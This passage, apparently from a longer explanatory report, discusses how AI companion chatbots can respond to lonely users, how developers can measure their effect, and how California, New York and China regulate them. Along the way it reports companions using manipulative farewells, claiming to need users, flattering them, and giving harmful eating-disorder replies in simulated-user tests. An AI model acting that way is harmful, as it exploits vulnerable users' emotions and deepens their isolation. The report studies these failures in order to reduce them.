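The conditional position suits her best, provided she can change the aim. She may have begun by asking the companion to help her get along better with her husband, but it shouldn't hold her to that aim once she wants to leave him. A companion that acts hurt when she logs off would be making the same kind of demand she is trying to escape.

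## What a companion should say and do, and what rules require

The evidence best supports a companion that acknowledges a lonely user's hurt, doesn't assume the worst about other people, and helps plan a small step toward contact with someone if the user wants that. Researchers have tested parts of this approach, but not the whole approach in a companion. California, New York and China now regulate companions, mainly by requiring help for suicidal users and notices that the chatbot is AI. Of the three, only China restricts flattery and attempts to stop users from leaving a conversation.

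### One message and three replies

Suppose Elena, who started a new job in the spring, writes to her companion one evening that her colleagues went to lunch without her and that nobody wants her around. A companion that only comforts might reply:

> I'm so sorry. It hurts to be left out, and you didn't deserve to be treated like that. I'm here, and you can tell me as much as you like.

Elena would probably feel better for a while, since friendly chatbots relieve loneliness in the moment, apparently by making people feel heard. But the words "treated like that" imply that her colleagues did something to her, when all she knows is that they went to lunch. The reply also leaves her with the same expectations when she goes to work tomorrow.

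A companion that only refers her elsewhere might write:

> I'm sorry you're feeling this way. I'm an AI and can't replace human connection. Please consider reaching out to a friend, a family member or a counselor.

This reply at least points Elena toward other people. But she has just said that nobody wants her, and it doesn't help her find someone who does. By contrast, the Hong Kong callers who used behavioral activation helped people choose and plan an activity. Elena may also hear the referral as one more rejection.

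The third reply combines sympathy with a question and an offer:

> Ouch, that would sting. Do you know how the lunch came about? And is there anyone in the group you find easy to talk to? If you like, we can think of something small to ask them this week, or we can just talk tonight.

The first sentence acknowledges the feeling without judging the colleagues. The experiments on feeling heard support this approach, as does Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm tone did not make people more certain they were right.

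The question about the lunch comes from CBT, which reduced loneliness in the Swedish online trial and, over a single week, in the Psy-Bot trial. The question is deliberately open because clinicians criticized CRBot's leading questions. "Couldn't they just have been in a hurry?" would be leading, and the companion doesn't know whether they were in a hurry.

The idea of taking a small step comes from behavioral activation, which did slightly better than friendly chat in a Hong Kong study. Suppose Elena gets on with Tom, who sits opposite her, and decides to ask him on Wednesday to get a sandwich the next day. Before she asks him, the companion asks how likely he is to agree, and she guesses 10%. On Wednesday evening, it asks what he said. The students in Sandstrom's study came to expect less rejection in a similar way, though they were not especially lonely.

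The offer to just talk lets Elena turn down the plan and still continue the conversation, though nobody has tested whether the offer softens the suggestion. A real companion should also spread the reply over several messages, since someone who is upset may not want to answer two questions at once.

"Nobody wants me around" can be a sign of suicidal thinking. If Elena added that everyone would be better off without her, the companion should stop discussing the lunch, ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, and refer her to a crisis line.

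### When the user is right

One missed lunch is weak evidence that Elena's colleagues dislike her, but it is still evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much it should count. As an invented example, suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that they disliked her. If they do, they leave her out of 90% of lunches. If they don't, they still go without her 40% of the time, because someone suggests lunch while she is away from her desk. The probability that they dislike her is now:

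(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.36

She has some reason to worry, but it is still more likely that they don't dislike her. If they go without her three times in a row, and each lunch counts as separate evidence, the probability becomes:

(0.2 × 0.9³) / (0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.4³) ≈ 0.74

After the third lunch, the evidence is against innocent explanations, and a companion would do better to stop proposing them. It could instead help Elena ask Tom whether something is wrong, look for company elsewhere or, if her colleagues are bullying her, decide whom to tell. If she mentions that she has been snapping at people, apologizing may help more than any of these.

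Tom may also turn Elena down, and she may take that as proof that she was right, so the companion should ask exactly what he said. If he had a dentist's appointment and suggested Friday, then what she feared didn't happen, even though he declined as she predicted. If he simply said no, she might prefer to try someone else, not necessarily this week.

### Six behaviors and their evidence

In the table, "tested in AI" means that researchers varied the behavior in a chatbot, though not with people chosen for being lonely.

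| Behavior | Evidence | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|
| Not endorsing unsupported hostile readings of other people | Tested in AI: after a quarrel, people were less willing to make amends if the chatbot agreed with them than if it criticized them | Someone whose colleagues or partner really are mistreating them feels disbelieved |
| Planning contact and following up | Carried over from human trials: planning activities did slightly better than friendly calls | It turns into nagging, or a refusal confirms the user's fears |
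| Easy goodbyes | Tested in AI: people left sooner after a neutral farewell than after a manipulative one | A curt farewell hurts someone who wanted a kind word |
| Not claiming to need the user | Tested in AI: such claims delayed goodbyes and made people keener to quit the app | The companion sounds indifferent to whether the user comes back |
| Adjusting to people with few ties | Untested | The companion decides too early that comfort is all the user can have |
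| Choosing when to make a suggestion | Untested | Too early, it sounds dismissive, and too late, the user has already gone |

Planning contact counts as carried over because the Flourish trial did not test the app's social suggestions separately.

A companion can be warm without claiming to need people. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang of OpenAI writes that the aim is for ChatGPT to be warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". Jang objects to giving it romantic interests or a fear of death, because this would invite dependence and confusion. A user may miss out on some comfort from feeling needed, but they could get it by supporting someone who actually benefits.

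A companion needs to know which users have few ties before it can adjust to them, so it could ask new users who they see in a typical week. Someone who answers "nobody" needs suggestions that don't depend on already having a friend, such as a walking group, a volunteer role or, for someone who can't go out, a regular call from a befriending service. The companion should ask again after a few months, because circumstances change and lonely people can overlook a neighbor who would be glad to hear from them.

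Common sense suggests that a companion should acknowledge the problem before making a suggestion, make at most one per conversation, and not make it when the user says goodbye. At two in the morning, it can help the user write a message to send the next day. Researchers could test timing by having a companion make the same suggestion in its first reply, after the user has explained what happened, or the following day, and then checking whether people acted on it and whether they felt rejected.

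Developers should also announce such changes and explain why they are making them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that after Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users called their companions "cold" and "hollow". Several users described Character.AI's later ban on open-ended chat for under-18s as "absolute hell", though the researchers consider that ban necessary. These accounts come from Reddit posts, so they can't show how many people felt this way. Still, someone whose companion has claimed to miss them every night for a year may be hurt if it stops without explanation.

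### What a developer should measure

Session length and ratings can't show whether a companion reduces loneliness. If Elena chats for 15 minutes less each evening, she may be bored with the companion or out with Tom. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimize for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To tell which time is beneficial, a company has to find out what happens in users' lives.

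The most useful measures are loneliness over several months and time spent with people. A company could give volunteers the three-item UCLA scale when they join and again after one, three, six and 12 months. The questions should specify that they refer to people, and separate questions should cover AI. Only time with people the user wants to see should count. Asking users how much rejection they expect would also help.

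These figures mean little without a randomized comparison, such as one between equally warm versions that do and don't help users plan contact. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs roughly:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / SMD²

Detecting an SMD of 0.3 in either direction takes about 174 people per group. Detecting 0.1, roughly the size of the differences in the Hong Kong trial after a year, takes about 1,568. The three-week Replika trial had fewer than 80 people per group, but a company with millions of users could easily run the larger trial. If 61% dropped out, as in Hong Kong, it would have to recruit about 4,000 people per group. If the loneliest people leave, the results will be biased however many it recruits, so the company should also survey those who have deleted the app.

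Some problems are easier to find before release. Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika with simulated users, who made small talk before raising anything risky because companions often behave differently toward new accounts. A second model checked each simulated user's message and had it rewritten if it didn't fit the character. The average rate of harmful replies was 15.2%, but the rate reached 62.5% when simulated users with eating disorders talked about ways to make up for having eaten.

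A developer could use the same method with two versions of Elena who make the same complaint, one after missing a single lunch and the other with evidence of months of bullying. A companion that always agrees would fail the first test, and one that always looks for innocent explanations would fail the second. Simulated users can't become less lonely, so this method can only supplement a trial with people.

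### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's guidance comes closest to the combined reply. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages behavior that could add to isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user sees the assistant as a companion, and includes examples about loneliness and relationship advice. OpenAI placed the section at the "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation, so in principle a company that builds a girlfriend app on OpenAI's models can't instruct them to cut users off from their friends.

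OpenAI has since rewritten the document. The October 29, 2026 version is organized around five values, including human agency and care, and changes some default behaviors, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements. The announcement does not mention real-world ties, so developers should check the current text before relying on the 2025 wording.

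OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes adding emotional reliance to the company's standard safety tests for future models. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* explains that ChatGPT should recognize when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support and encourage contact with people or professional help. This is reasonable, but if done clumsily, it would look much like the reply that only refers Elena elsewhere. Testing replies also can't show whether users become less lonely.

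In March 2026, OpenAI reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in one ChatGPT model. These resemble the tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas's farewell experiment, which was to hint that there was one more thing to say. In October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for users on its free and Go plans, but left the main GPT-6 model on its Plus and Pro plans unchanged.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the ...". Honesty and care both favor acknowledging that the lunch hurt Elena without pretending to know why it happened. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm so that the company can direct users to support. Ordinary loneliness would not usually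 trigger the classifier, so Claude's reply to Elena depends on how Anthropic has trained it.

*AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes a stricter instruction that Claude should be careful not to let users develop "emotional attachment to, dependence on, or inappropriate familiarity with Claude". A reader objected that this is especially bad for people who have no other relationships. The objection has some merit because a companion can prevent attachment just by being dull, which wouldn't help anyone make friends. Preventing dependence makes more sense when users also get help meeting people.

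### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, became law in October 2025. New York's law is also in force. China's rules took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). The table compares their main requirements.

| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is AI | Known minors, and anyone whom the chatbot could mislead into thinking it human | Everyone, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Everyone, with prominent reminders for users who show signs of dependence |
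| Reminder about breaks or time | Known minors, every three hours | None | Everyone, every two hours of continuous use |
| Suicidal users | Refer them to a crisis service | Refer them to a crisis service | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Penalties | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers |

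Both American laws would allow any of the three replies to Elena. They mainly cover whether users know they are talking to a machine and what happens if they are suicidal. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a notice that the user "is not communicating with a human". The New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* also includes a duty to refer suicidal users to help. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

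An earlier draft of California's law would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use a companion more, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law has no such rule. A later analysis by the California Legislature reports that amendments also dropped the three-hourly reminders for users not known to be minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and that the bill lost some support as a result.

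From July 2027, companies must report to California each year how often they referred users to crisis services and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. The reports won't show whether anyone became less lonely, and more referrals could mean either that users are more distressed or that the company has become better at noticing distress.

China's rules address the companion's behavior more directly. They ban catering to users so excessively that it causes dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. Companies may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not hold the user by continuing the conversation. That would rule out most of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues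 found.

The ban on excessive catering will be harder to enforce. One reply that takes Elena's side probably wouldn't break it, because the wording seems to require damage to her relationships as well as flattery. The rule about goals is weak for a different reason, which is that a companion can displace friends even if its maker never intended it to. The rules require companies to assess safety before launch and again when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers hours of use, users' ages and complaints, but the listed topics don't include loneliness or contact with other people.

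Users must provide information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact, but the loneliest users may have nobody to name. Others may name a partner who later becomes abusive, so companies should let users change the contact easily and privately.

Rules for companion AI may miss some of the displacement of human contact that researchers have measured. China exempts work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, and California exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as productivity. Yet in the trial where people gave up AI for two weeks and saw others more, most had been using ChatGPT mainly for productivity. A general chatbot that also provides emotional support could fall under either law, but neither law addresses a user asking it for a recipe instead of phoning an aunt.

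### Do reminders and break prompts work?

The case for repeatedly reminding people that a companion is AI is mostly theoretical. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues that people start to treat a chatbot as human even though they know it isn't, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. No trial described here tested whether reminders interrupt attachment or make anyone less lonely.

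Knowing that a companion is AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent attachment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who uninstalled a role-play app because he was spending more and more time on it. He knew that the knight who protected him there was "just lines of code", but he felt broken without her. Many participants in De Freitas's experiments knew they were talking to a chatbot and still felt less lonely afterward. These people would have learned nothing new from a reminder that the companion was AI. A reminder might still work by interrupting them, as Bores suggests, but then a message about something else might work just as well.

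Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's warning that reminders could distress lonely users is therefore reasonable. If Elena has just described her lunch hour and a notice appears stating that she isn't communicating with a human, she may take it to mean that nobody is listening. But this too is untested, and some users may hardly notice a message they see every day.

Honesty is a better reason to notify users that a companion isn't human. People are entitled to know what they are talking to, whether or not knowing makes them less attached, and some of De Freitas's participants mistook a chatbot for a person. This justifies a clear notice at the start and a truthful answer whenever someone asks. It is a weaker reason to interrupt Elena every three hours, since she is unlikely to have forgotten. From August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act also requires companion providers to disclose that their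 chatbots aren't human, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

Most people will rarely see a break prompt. China requires one after two hours of continuous use, while the heaviest user in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged 28 minutes a day. Someone who chats for half an hour six times a day may never see a prompt, despite spending three hours with the companion. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this prompt among the duties toward users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone. Some people will see the prompt in the middle of a bad night, when they may have no one else to talk to.

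A prompt might work better if it referred to something the user had planned. "You wanted to message Tom before bed" gives Elena a reason to stop, while "You have been chatting for two hours" may only embarrass her. This is a guess, but companies could test it cheaply by randomly assigning regular users to get reminders that the companion is an AI, general break prompts, prompts based on their own plans, unrelated messages at the same times, or no interruption. Comparing the prompts with the unrelated messages would show whether the wording matters or only the pause. Researchers would need to measure distress right after each message, and loneliness and time spent with people over the following months.
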